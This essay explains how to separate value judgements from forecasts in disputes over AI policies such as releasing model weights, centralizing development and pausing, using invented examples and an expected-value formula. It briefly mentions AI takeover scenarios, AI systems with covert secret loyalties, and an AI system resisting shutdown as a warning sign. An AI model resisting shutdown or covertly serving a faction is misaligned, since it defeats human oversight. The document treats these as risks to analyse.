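# Separating values from forecasts in disputes over whether an AI policy does good or harm

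## Two ways to disagree about an AI policy

AI governance concerns who may build advanced AI systems, how fast, and under what rules. Many disputes over it are between people who all want to avoid a catastrophe. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez describe people who share goals such as democratic accountability and lower catastrophic risk but reach very different conclusions about what to do.

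Suppose a company has trained a powerful AI model and must decide whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Ana opposes release and Ben supports it, though they expect the same consequences. Both think release would make a mass attack with AI-designed weapons somewhat more likely, and would make it somewhat less likely that a handful of people end up controlling AI and, through it, everyone else. They disagree about release because Ana thinks such an attack would be much worse than lasting tyranny, while Ben thinks the tyranny would be much worse.

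Now suppose instead that Ana and Ben think both outcomes are equally terrible. Ana expects release to help attackers a great deal and do little against tyranny, while Ben expects the reverse. Ana would still oppose release and Ben would still support it, and an onlooker would probably hear much the same arguments as before.

### Three policies in dispute

A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone download, inspect and modify the model and run it on their own machines. A developer that withholds the weights instead sells access through its own servers, where it can filter or cut off use. The main reason for release is that it spreads capability. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organizations, argues that a few closed models would leave critical technology with a few providers. The main reason against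 release is the risk of misuse that nobody can reverse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, replied in July 2026 that developers can hardly put guardrails on open models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw the weights later. The letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

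Centralization means merging the leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do) into one project, usually with a government in charge or closely involved. A merger would remove much of the incentive rival projects have to neglect safety for speed. But the merged project would hold far more power than any single rival did, and no competitor would be left with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Hadshar and Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), guess that centralizing Western development is probably net bad for this reason, and stress how unsure they are. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favors a project run by a coalition of democracies in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Fear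 of concentrated power can also lead people to favor nationalization. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants public ownership in order to take AI out of the hands of oligarchs.

A pause halts the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It is the strictest form of what Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls capability restraint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The main argument against a pause is that others may not stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks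 that authoritarian states must not develop such models first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He does want a slower pace. Many employees of AI companies also want one, or at least the option of one. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 who backed a July request that the US government support work on the tools needed for a slowdown.

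### The outcomes at stake

Five outcomes recur in these arguments. The simplest is extinction, the death of every human being. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause it.

In an AI takeover without extinction, people survive, but AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. This could happen gradually, without a revolt, as David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Once machines do the work, firms and governments that keep humans in important roles fall behind those that don't, and people lose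 their jobs, then their influence over the state. Duvenaud says this could happen even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' instructions.

Power concentration differs in that a small group of people rules, using AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control. Hadshar and Davidson's worries about a single project include AI systems with secret loyalties, which covertly serve one person or faction and which outsiders would be less likely to detect if few of them had the skill to look.

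A misuse catastrophe is mass harm that people cause with AI, for example through a biological or cyber attack. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei gives the example of a capable model that helps someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defense takes years even in the best case.

In the last outcome, humanity survives but the future falls far short of what it could have been. This is easy to overlook because nobody has to die. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks it is likely. He puts humanity's chance of getting through the century without a near-total loss of value above 80 percent, but expects the future after that to be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Such a future could still seem wonderful by present standards. This outcome is especially relevant to pauses, because a world that permanently gave up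 advanced AI might be an example of it.

In ordinary speech these outcomes overlap. For example, a takeover may end in extinction, and a dictator may come to power through an engineered plague. Anyone who wants to add them up first has to define them so that they don't overlap.

### Value judgements and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or what would happen if someone adopted a policy. A value judgement is a claim about how good or bad an outcome would be. Duvenaud's scenario has drawn both kinds of objection. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentions critics who find it really unlikely and others who find it likely but not necessarily undesirable. Better evidence about labor markets might persuade critics who doubt the forecast, but it would not sway someone who already accepts the forecast and does not mind the outcome.

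One argument can contain both a value judgement and a forecast. Katja Grace, who wants to stop dangerous AI soon, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. That is mainly a judgement about how bad two errors are. She also forecasts that if development stopped, the risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time would be low. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy disagrees on both points in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026). Wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", a long slump from which the field would struggle to restart. Even if the two writers agreed on how investors would react, they could still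 disagree about how much it matters.

Everyday wording often hides whether a speaker is making a forecast or a value judgment. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei names AI-powered authoritarian states as his "primary concern" and misuse or badly aligned models as his secondary one. He may think the first more probable, or worse, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, contains a similar mixture. According to the report, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on the risk tolerance of whoever decides. Testers can assess whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, but how much risk to tolerate is a value judgment.

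The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew this distinction in the mid-twentieth century, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he held that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that this can help with disagreements in attitude, but that people who agree on all the facts may still be opposed. Stevenson also thought that attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant. In a dispute over an AI policy, for example, a forecast about dictatorship has no bearing on the verdict of someone who does not mind dictatorship.

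The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. applied a similar distinction to policy advice in *The Honest Broker* (2007). When a tornado approaches a building, the people inside all want to live, so they need information about the storm. If the same people debate abortion, no measurement will bring them to agreement. The economist David Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, adds that scientists sometimes treat a dispute like the one over abortion as if it were about a tornado, and gives climate change as an example.

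How to resolve a disagreement about AI policy depends on whether people differ in their forecasts or their values. Evidence can narrow a gap in forecasts. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unclear how much risk open models add beyond what closed ones already pose, and Amodei wants testing before release to answer questions of that kind. A vote would be no use for deciding whether a model can help build a virus. When people differ in their values, for example over whether tyranny is worse than plague, a laboratory study won't help, but they can argue (by pressing each other on hard cases, for instance), compromise, or vote.

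Evidence may also come too late. Irving's title makes this complaint about the most important questions in AI, and nobody can check a forecast about a takeover by waiting. Evidence can therefore narrow the disagreement at best, and sometimes it will not do even that.

### The value of an intervention

An intervention, in what follows, is a specified policy compared with a specified alternative, such as releasing a given model's weights rather than withholding them. To find its value, take each outcome in turn, multiply how bad the outcome is by how much the intervention changes its probability, add up the results, and reverse the sign of the total:

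$$V = -\sum_i w_i \,\Delta p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the outcome weight, which measures how bad outcome $i$ is on a scale that all the outcomes share. $\Delta p_i$ is the probability of that outcome with the intervention minus its probability under the alternative, in percentage points. Because the weights measure badness, the minus sign is needed so that a policy that makes bad outcomes less likely comes out positive. Each person supplies their own weights, which are value judgements, and their own probability changes, which are forecasts.

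The sum includes only changes in probability, so Irving's 50 percent is not part of it. We can't tell from that figure whether a pause would help without knowing whether the pause would raise or lower it, and by how much.

The numbers for Ana and Ben below are invented. The example includes only two outcomes, misuse catastrophe and power concentration. Futures with neither have a weight of zero.

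| | Weight of misuse | Weight of concentration | Change in misuse | Change in concentration | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values differ: Ana | 10 | 5 | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Values differ: Ben | 5 | 10 | +2 | −3 | +20 |
| Forecasts differ: Ana | 10 | 10 | +3 | −1 | −20 |
| Forecasts differ: Ben | 10 | 10 | +1 | −3 | +20 |

In the top row, Ana's sum is −(10 × 2 + 5 × (−3)), which is −(20 − 15), or −5. Ben applies his own weights to the same two forecasts and gets −(10 − 30), or +20. The sign of an intervention is the sign of its value, which is positive if the policy makes the expected outcome better than the alternative would and negative if it makes it worse. Release therefore has a negative sign for Ana and a positive one for Ben.

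Hadshar and Davidson use "sign" the same way when they say that the sign of a single project's effect is unclear, both on racing with China and on protecting model weights from theft. They also pose a question that no forecast answers: whether to prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China to AGI and more likely to become a dictatorship, or one where both are less likely.

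Under the forecasts in the top two rows, release comes out positive for anyone who thinks misuse is less than one and a half times as bad as concentration, and negative for anyone who thinks it is worse than that. If testing convinced both Ana and Ben that release would raise the chance of misuse by one point instead of two, Ana's sum would become −(10 − 15), or +5, and she would join Ben in favoring release. Neither would have changed their mind about how bad tyranny or plague would be. So evidence can sometimes end a policy dispute that began with a difference in values, by showing that the trade-off is milder than both sides had thought. Working out how much of a disagreement is due to values and how much to forecasts takes a more elaborate method than this one.

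Lowering the probability of one outcome raises the probability of others, and the formula includes the value of those others. A calculation by MacAskill shows how much this can matter. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the future after survival is worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. Removing the whole 20-point risk of extinction then gains only 2 percent of the best future's value, because the people it saves go on to a mediocre future. Making that future the best feasible one, while leaving the extinction risk in place, gains 72 percent, or 36 times as much. (MacAskill suspects that improving the future is harder than preventing extinction, and he does not conclude that extinction is a minor concern.) Someone who expected survivors to reach 90 percent of the best future's value would get the opposite ordering, with a gain of 18 percent from preventing extinction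 and 8 percent from improving what follows.

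## Defining the policy and the outcomes, and asking how bad each is

The numbers for Ana and Ben were given, but real opponents have to supply their own. Comparing those numbers is useful only if both sides are judging the same policy and mean the same things by words like "misuse" and "takeover". So the first step is to state the policy and list the outcomes. The next steps are to clear up disagreements that are only about words, ask each person how bad each outcome would be, and check whether any forecasts got mixed into the answers.

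### Stating the policy and its alternative

The name of a policy leaves most of its details open. A company that "releases the weights" might publish its best model or one that is a year behind, and might offer it to everyone or only to researchers it has vetted. The alternative can vary just as much. Someone may think that releasing a model is better than withholding it forever, but worse than withholding it for six months while software companies fix the flaws the model can find. If one opponent is comparing release with permanent withholding and the other with a six-month delay, they can reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about anything. A usable statement specifies which models the policy covers, whom it binds, how long it lasts, who enforces it and what would end it, and gives the same details for the alternative.

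People use "pause" for especially varied policies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill he put forward with Representative Greg Casar, gives an end condition only for the pause, which would last until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. How much the ban covers depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders's essay defines it as a mind smarter than any human that can operate beyond our control, while the bill summary includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Someone who supports the pause but rejects a permanent ban that broad would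 not know how to answer a pollster who asked about "the Sanders plan".

Other proposals in the same debate differ on nearly every point:

| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Development of advanced AI | Developers in the United States | A new agency has rules and model reviews in place |
| Ban in the same bill | Development and use of superintelligence | The same developers, and other countries if they agree | Nothing |
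| Pause that Lifland wants | AI research and development | The United States, ahead of a deal with China | A deal to slow down replaces it, or talks fail |
| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | Use of a much more capable new model to improve later models | Companies at the frontier | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | The same use | Anthropic | 14 days pass |

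Amodei does not call the waiting periods a pause. His objection to pausing, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies and has no exit condition. Under Lifland's pause, development would resume if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Amodei might well object to that too, perhaps because he thinks China would catch up during the talks. But he and Lifland would then at least be making different forecasts about the same policy.

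In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) treats slowing down and stopping as separate policies. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

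The stated length of a policy can also mislead. Lifland estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so anyone who judges a "six-week pause" by its name is probably picturing a much bigger policy. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if a company kept this up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by about two months. These middle estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low.

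The statement of the policy should also include what people may do during a pause. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. A pause might have that effect if it stopped safety research too, but might make a takeover less likely if it exempted that research.

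The statement of the policy should leave out what happens after the policy ends. Grace expects development to restart after a stop, and wolajacy doubts it. Even if both were considering a law that halts development for exactly two years, they could disagree about what investors would do in the third. If each of them wrote that forecast into the definition of the policy, they would seem to be judging different policies, one a temporary pause and the other a permanent one, and their disagreement about the forecast would be hidden.

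### Listing the outcomes

A good list has a place for every possible future and never puts one future in two places. It also needs a date, because "AI takeover" without one could mean next year or in a thousand years. For Ana and Ben's argument about release, a list might classify how things stand at the end of 2050:

- AI takeover: AI systems have gained lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone is still alive.
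- Power concentration: there has been no AI takeover, but a small group of people has used AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control.
- Misuse catastrophe: neither of the above is the case, but people using AI as a tool have killed at least a million people within a single year.
- None of these.

Because the last entry, "none of these", makes the list complete, the arithmetic can be checked. The probabilities add up to 100 percent both with and without the policy, so the changes must add up to zero. Ana and Ben at first agreed that release would raise the risk of misuse by two points and lower the risk of concentration by three, which meant that the probability of "none of these" had to rise by one point. Someone whose changes don't add up to zero has left out an outcome or counted one twice.

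Suppose a dictator comes to power through an engineered plague that kills millions. Under the rules above, this counts as power concentration, and the deaths are left out. Counting it under both headings would count its probability twice and assume that the two harms together are exactly as bad as the sum of the two separately. If Ana and Ben think such a future is likely enough to matter, they should give it its own entry.

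Ana and Ben can test the definitions by sorting invented cases separately and comparing results. One case might be a government that uses AI surveillance to cancel elections and falls after eight years, where they have to decide whether its control was lasting. Another could be the gradual loss of influence that Duvenaud describes, in which every AI system obeys its operators but people still end up powerless. Ana may call this an AI takeover, while Ben puts it under "none of these" because nobody's will was overridden at any particular moment. If they sort the cases differently, they need a better definition before either gives a number.

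Whether a policy appears to reduce a risk can depend on the date at which the list of outcomes ends. If a pause only delays an inevitable AI takeover from 2045 to 2055, it removes the entire risk on a list that ends in 2050 but none of it on a list that ends in 2100. If ten more years of ordinary life have value, the first list overstates the benefit of the pause and the second omits it. The solution is to use the later end date and list a takeover by 2050 separately from a takeover after 2050.

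The "None of these" category can also cause problems, because it includes wonderful futures, mediocre ones and, on this list, an asteroid strike. Giving them all a single weight of zero does no harm as long as the policy doesn't change their relative probabilities. Releasing one model may barely change them, but a pause could shift probability from futures with advanced AI to futures that have permanently given it up. Those two kinds of future need separate entries when the policy is a pause.

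### Banning the word "catastrophe"

People who have agreed on a list of outcomes may still argue in looser terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found unclear language on both sides of the public debate. The AI executive Aidan Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably when criticizing the focus on such dangers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of them, seems to have done the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. They note that in philosophy the term also covers a permanent collapse of civilization and dystopias from which nobody can recover. A dictatorship that lasts forever is therefore an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense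 but not under the proposed definition.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out whether a word is causing an argument. He begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

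Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and its synonyms. The parties then look for a sentence without those words that they still disagree about and whose truth would help settle the original question. If they find one, at least part of the dispute is real, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If the sentence contains another suspicious word, they ban that one too. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was most likely only verbal.

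Suppose Ana says that releasing a certain model risks a catastrophe, and Ben says it doesn't. Asked to avoid the word "catastrophe," Ana might say that release makes it more likely that someone will kill 60 people with a chemical weapon. Ben might accept that and agree with her about how terrible it would be. Then they disagreed only because Ben reserves "catastrophe" for events that kill thousands, so their dispute is settled. If Ben says instead that the model could not help anyone make such a weapon, they have different forecasts. If he accepts the forecast but gives the 60 deaths much less weight than Ana does relative to a small added chance of tyranny, they have different values.

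Both uses of the word have official backing. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which guides how the company handles its most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

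Lawmakers have also changed the number of victims that makes a catastrophe. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people. Its replacement (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's threshold of more than 50. The two best-known state laws therefore now have the same threshold, although people who learned the number from the first RAISE Act may think they differ. Illinois has adopted a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

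Chalmers points out that in law a verbal question can have serious consequences. A company needs to know whether an incident that injures 60 people meets the legal definition. But the legal definitions work poorly in a list of outcomes, because they put a chemical attack that injures 60 people in the same class as the extinction of humanity, and nobody can give one sensible weight to both. They also miss much of what Ben fears. A small group could take lasting control of a country without killing 50 people or destroying any property, and the New York text excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Someone who used this definition to judge release would therefore count harm on one side of the dispute and almost none on the other.

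When the two sides define a word differently, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label and continuing with the labels. Ana and Ben could talk about catastrophe₁, with more than 50 victims, and catastrophe₂, with thousands, and ask how release affects each. Many disputes are partly verbal, so this often narrows an argument without ending it. Chalmers offers the method as a rule of thumb, because if people ban a word as basic as "good", they may have no words left to state a moral disagreement that remains.

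### How wording changes survey answers

In a conversation, Ben can ask Ana what she means. A survey respondent usually can't ask, and has to guess. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported on a 2023 survey in which AI researchers each answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

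| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The middle question asks about the narrowest cause. Losing control of AI is one way in which advances in AI could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet it got the higher median, as it had in the 2022 survey. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to picture. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is reasonable because people like round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5 to 10. The means are closer together, but the gap of 3.2 points between the first two means is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain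 it.

Another question in the same survey asked how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among outcomes, and on average they gave only 9 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That category should be at least as large as extinction and permanent disempowerment combined, unless some respondents thought disempowerment wasn't extremely bad. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the number. If so, that is a reason to show people the full list of outcomes before asking about any one of them.

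The largest effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from a 2023 study by Karger and others, who asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Respondents gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think experts with training in numbers might be less easily swayed, though probably not immune.

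Differences in wording also make it hard to compare groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2 percent. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added remark about "unimpeded" development, respondents picked a range instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is a real difference of opinion. Ana and Ben can at least avoid the wording problem by answering identical questions, each in more than one form.

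### Asking how bad each outcome is

Once the list is settled, each person can say how bad each outcome would be. It helps to do this before anyone brings up the policy, because people who know which answer would support their side may lean toward it. Each person should also imagine that the outcome has already happened, so that how likely they think it is doesn't affect how bad they say it would be.

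Ranking the outcomes from worst to best is the easiest task, and sometimes it is enough to show whether a policy does more good than harm. Ana and Ben at first shared the forecast that release would raise the risk of misuse by two points and lower the risk of concentration by three. Ben thinks concentration is worse, so for him release does more good than harm whatever his exact weights are, because it reduces the worse risk by more than it increases the other. Ana thinks misuse is worse, but her ranking isn't enough, because for her release does more harm than good only if misuse is more than one and a half times as bad as concentration.

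Trade-offs show how much worse Ana considers one outcome than another. She can give a misuse catastrophe a weight of 10 and "none of these" a weight of 0. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, like the size of a degree on a thermometer. Then someone asks how many percentage points of added concentration risk she would accept to remove one point of misuse risk. She says two at most. She therefore considers one point of misuse risk as bad as two points of concentration risk, so concentration gets a weight of 5.

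Her weight for AI takeover can come from a similar question: how many points of misuse risk would she accept to remove one point of takeover risk? It can also come from a gamble. Ana imagines choosing between a misuse catastrophe that is certain to happen and a lottery that leads either to an AI takeover or to none of these outcomes. The questioner varies the chance of a takeover until she finds the two options equally bad. Health economists use much the same device, the "standard gamble", to measure how bad people think an illness is. If Ana is indifferent when the chance of a takeover is $p$, then

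$$w_{\text{misuse}} = p \, w_{\text{takeover}} + (1-p) \times 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_{\text{takeover}} = \frac{w_{\text{misuse}}}{p}.$$

Asking in several ways shows how firm the weight is. The answers below are invented:

| Question to Ana | Answer | Weight of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| How many points of misuse risk would you accept to remove one point of takeover risk? | 4 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
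| How many points of concentration risk would you accept to remove one point of takeover risk? | 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| At what chance of takeover is the lottery as bad as a certain misuse catastrophe? | 20% | 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 |

These answers conflict. If one point of takeover is worth four of misuse, and one of misuse is worth two of concentration, Ana should have accepted eight points of concentration in the second row, but she stopped at six. People rarely have such numbers ready, and many react differently to a certain loss than to a small change in risk. The questioner can show Ana the conflict and let her revise her answers. If she can't decide, recording a range of 30 to 50 is more honest than averaging the answers, which would hide the fact that they differed.

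Whether the range matters depends on the policy. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of takeover by one point and raises the risk of misuse by two. Its value for Ana is her weight for takeover minus 20, which lies between +10 and +30, so it is positive however she resolves the conflict. If the policy raises the risk of misuse by four points instead, its value lies between −10 and +10, and Ana doesn't yet know whether she supports it.

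Only the ratios between one person's weights mean anything. If Ana doubled all of her weights, every value would double but keep its sign. So her 10 and Ben's 10 needn't stand for the same amount of badness, and the results for release, −5 for her and +20 for him, don't show that he cares four times as much. They can still compare their ratios, since Ana considers misuse twice as bad as concentration and Ben considers it half as bad.

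Some people will refuse to trade at all, and may say that no reduction in other risks could justify making a takeover more likely. The questioner can then ask whether they would accept a tiny increase, say one chance in a billion, in return for a large cut in the risk of a plague. Most people will probably trade at some point, and those who still refuse have a view that a weighted sum can't represent. Others refuse because they object to exposing people to a danger, whatever the result. They are objecting to the policy itself, so no weight on an outcome will capture their objection.

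### Forecasts hidden in a weight

A weight meant to reflect how bad an outcome is can easily include a prediction of how likely it is. The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share expressed this concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These scenarios are close to the two outcomes Ana and Ben are arguing about, but the equal percentages don't show that researchers thought them equally bad. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and their data can't separate the two.

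Asking people directly how bad each outcome is does not fully solve this, because an outcome like "AI takeover" covers many different futures. Suppose Ana gives it a weight of 40 and Ben gives it 15, and both give misuse 10. They seem to have different values. When the questioner asks what they had in mind, Ana says she was picturing a takeover that would probably kill everyone, and Ben says he was picturing one that most people would survive. The questioner then splits the outcome in two, and both give 60 to a takeover that ends in extinction and 10 to one with survivors.

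Their original weights were averages of these two, according to how likely each person thought extinction would be after a takeover:

$$w_{\text{takeover}} = q \, w_{\text{extinction}} + (1-q)\, w_{\text{survivors}}$$

Ana had assumed a 60 percent chance of extinction, which gives 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40. Ben had assumed 10 percent, which gives 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. The policy that lowers takeover risk by one point and raises misuse risk by two still has a value of +20 for Ana and −5 for Ben, as it did before the split. An onlooker would earlier have blamed their values for the disagreement, but now it is clear that they differ only about how deadly a takeover would be, which they can look for evidence about.

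A simple way to find hidden forecasts is to ask what further news about the outcome would change the person's weight. If Ana would lower hers on learning that everyone had survived, survival needs its own entry. The same question works for power concentration, where people may be assuming a cruel ruler or a mild one. (Whether human rulers would be worse than AI ones is a dispute in its own right, and it belongs with centralization.)

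Even the weight given to extinction depends on both forecasts and values. It measures how much worse extinction is than "none of these", so it depends on a forecast of how well people would do if they survived, as in MacAskill's calculation. It also depends on whether to count the lives of people not yet born, a question of values that becomes important when the policy is a pause.

Removing every prediction would require a separate entry for every possible history of the world, so people have to stop splitting entries at some point. It makes sense to stop when a finer list could no longer change the verdict. To check, each person can take an entry, assign weights to the best and worst versions they consider plausible, and calculate the policy's value with each weight. Suppose a takeover with survivors could deserve a weight anywhere from 5 to 20, depending on how the AI systems treat them.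 For Ana, the value of the last policy then ranges from +18 to +24. It is positive throughout, so she doesn't need to split the entry further. For Ben, it ranges from −9.5 to +4, so he needs to say more about what life after a takeover would be like before he can be sure that he opposes the policy.

Two people can also leave an entry whole if they expect the same mixture of outcomes inside it and think the policy wouldn't change that mixture. The second condition fails if, for example, a safety measure leaves the chance of a takeover at 10 percent but lowers the chance of a takeover that ends in extinction from 6 percent to 4. With a single entry for takeover, the measure appears to do nothing. With two entries and the weights above, its value is −(60 × (−2) + 10 × 2), or +100, far more than any other policy in these examples achieves.

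Sometimes splitting an outcome into narrower ones could still change the verdict, but neither person can usefully estimate how likely the narrower outcomes are. Then it is better to keep the broader outcome and write the assumed mixture next to its weight, for example "40, assuming a 60 percent chance that everyone dies". The weight still depends on a prediction, but anyone who disagrees with that prediction can substitute their own.

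## Asking for forecasts of what the policy would change

Once Ana and Ben have given their weights, they need forecasts of what the policy would change. Researchers often survey people about how likely a catastrophe is. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that under current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Such a figure may persuade a government to take the subject seriously, but like Irving's 50 percent chance of extinction, it doesn't show how a policy would change the risk.

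Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk of AI takeover at 20 percent if development continues. Ana expects a two-year pause to lower it to 15 percent, because researchers would have longer to make the systems safe. Ben expects the pause to raise it to 22 percent, because a less careful developer would take the lead. They want opposite policies even though they agree about the risk without a pause. If Ana instead put that risk at 40 percent and Ben put it at 4 percent, but both expected a pause to lower it by two percentage points, their disagreement about the risk would give them no reason to disagree about the pause.

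A total can also include a guess about whether the policy will happen. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the risk is 30 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one. Ana thinks a pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, so her total is 28 percent. Ben thinks it has a 90 percent chance, so his is 12 percent. Ana sounds far more worried than Ben, but they disagree only about how likely a pause is.

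The size of a risk limits how much a policy can reduce it, since nobody who puts a risk at 1 percent can expect to lower it by two points. For the study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 and how specific policies would affect it. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the experts' median was 5 percent, the superforecasters put the risk at 1 percent, and six policies together could halve the risk. Halving it would remove 2.5 percentage points from the experts' figure and half a point from the superforecasters'. If the policies also added one point of some equally bad risk, they would be worth adopting only on the experts' figure. So it is better to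 ask for effects in percentage points than as a fraction of the risk.

The question to ask is how likely each outcome on the list is with the intervention and how likely it is without it. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect forecast, $\Delta p_i$ in the formula for a policy's value.

### Why the risk given a pause is not the effect of a pause

"How likely is a catastrophe if there is a pause?" is a poor way to ask what a pause would change, because the answer also reflects the circumstances that would lead to one. Governments are more likely to pause after a warning sign, such as an AI system that resists being shut down, so the futures with a pause include an unusually large share of the dangerous ones.

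Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, with these invented numbers:

| | Futures | Futures with a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear | 200 | 150 | 30% | 40% |
| No warning signs | 800 | 50 | 2% | 4% |

A pause lowers the risk in both rows, but catastrophe is more common overall in the futures with a pause. Of the 200 futures with a pause, 46 end in catastrophe (30 percent of 150, plus 2 percent of 50), or 23 percent. Of the 800 without one, 50 end in catastrophe (40 percent of 50, plus 4 percent of 750), or about 6 percent. Anyone who mistook this difference for the effect of pausing would conclude that a pause raises the risk by 17 points.

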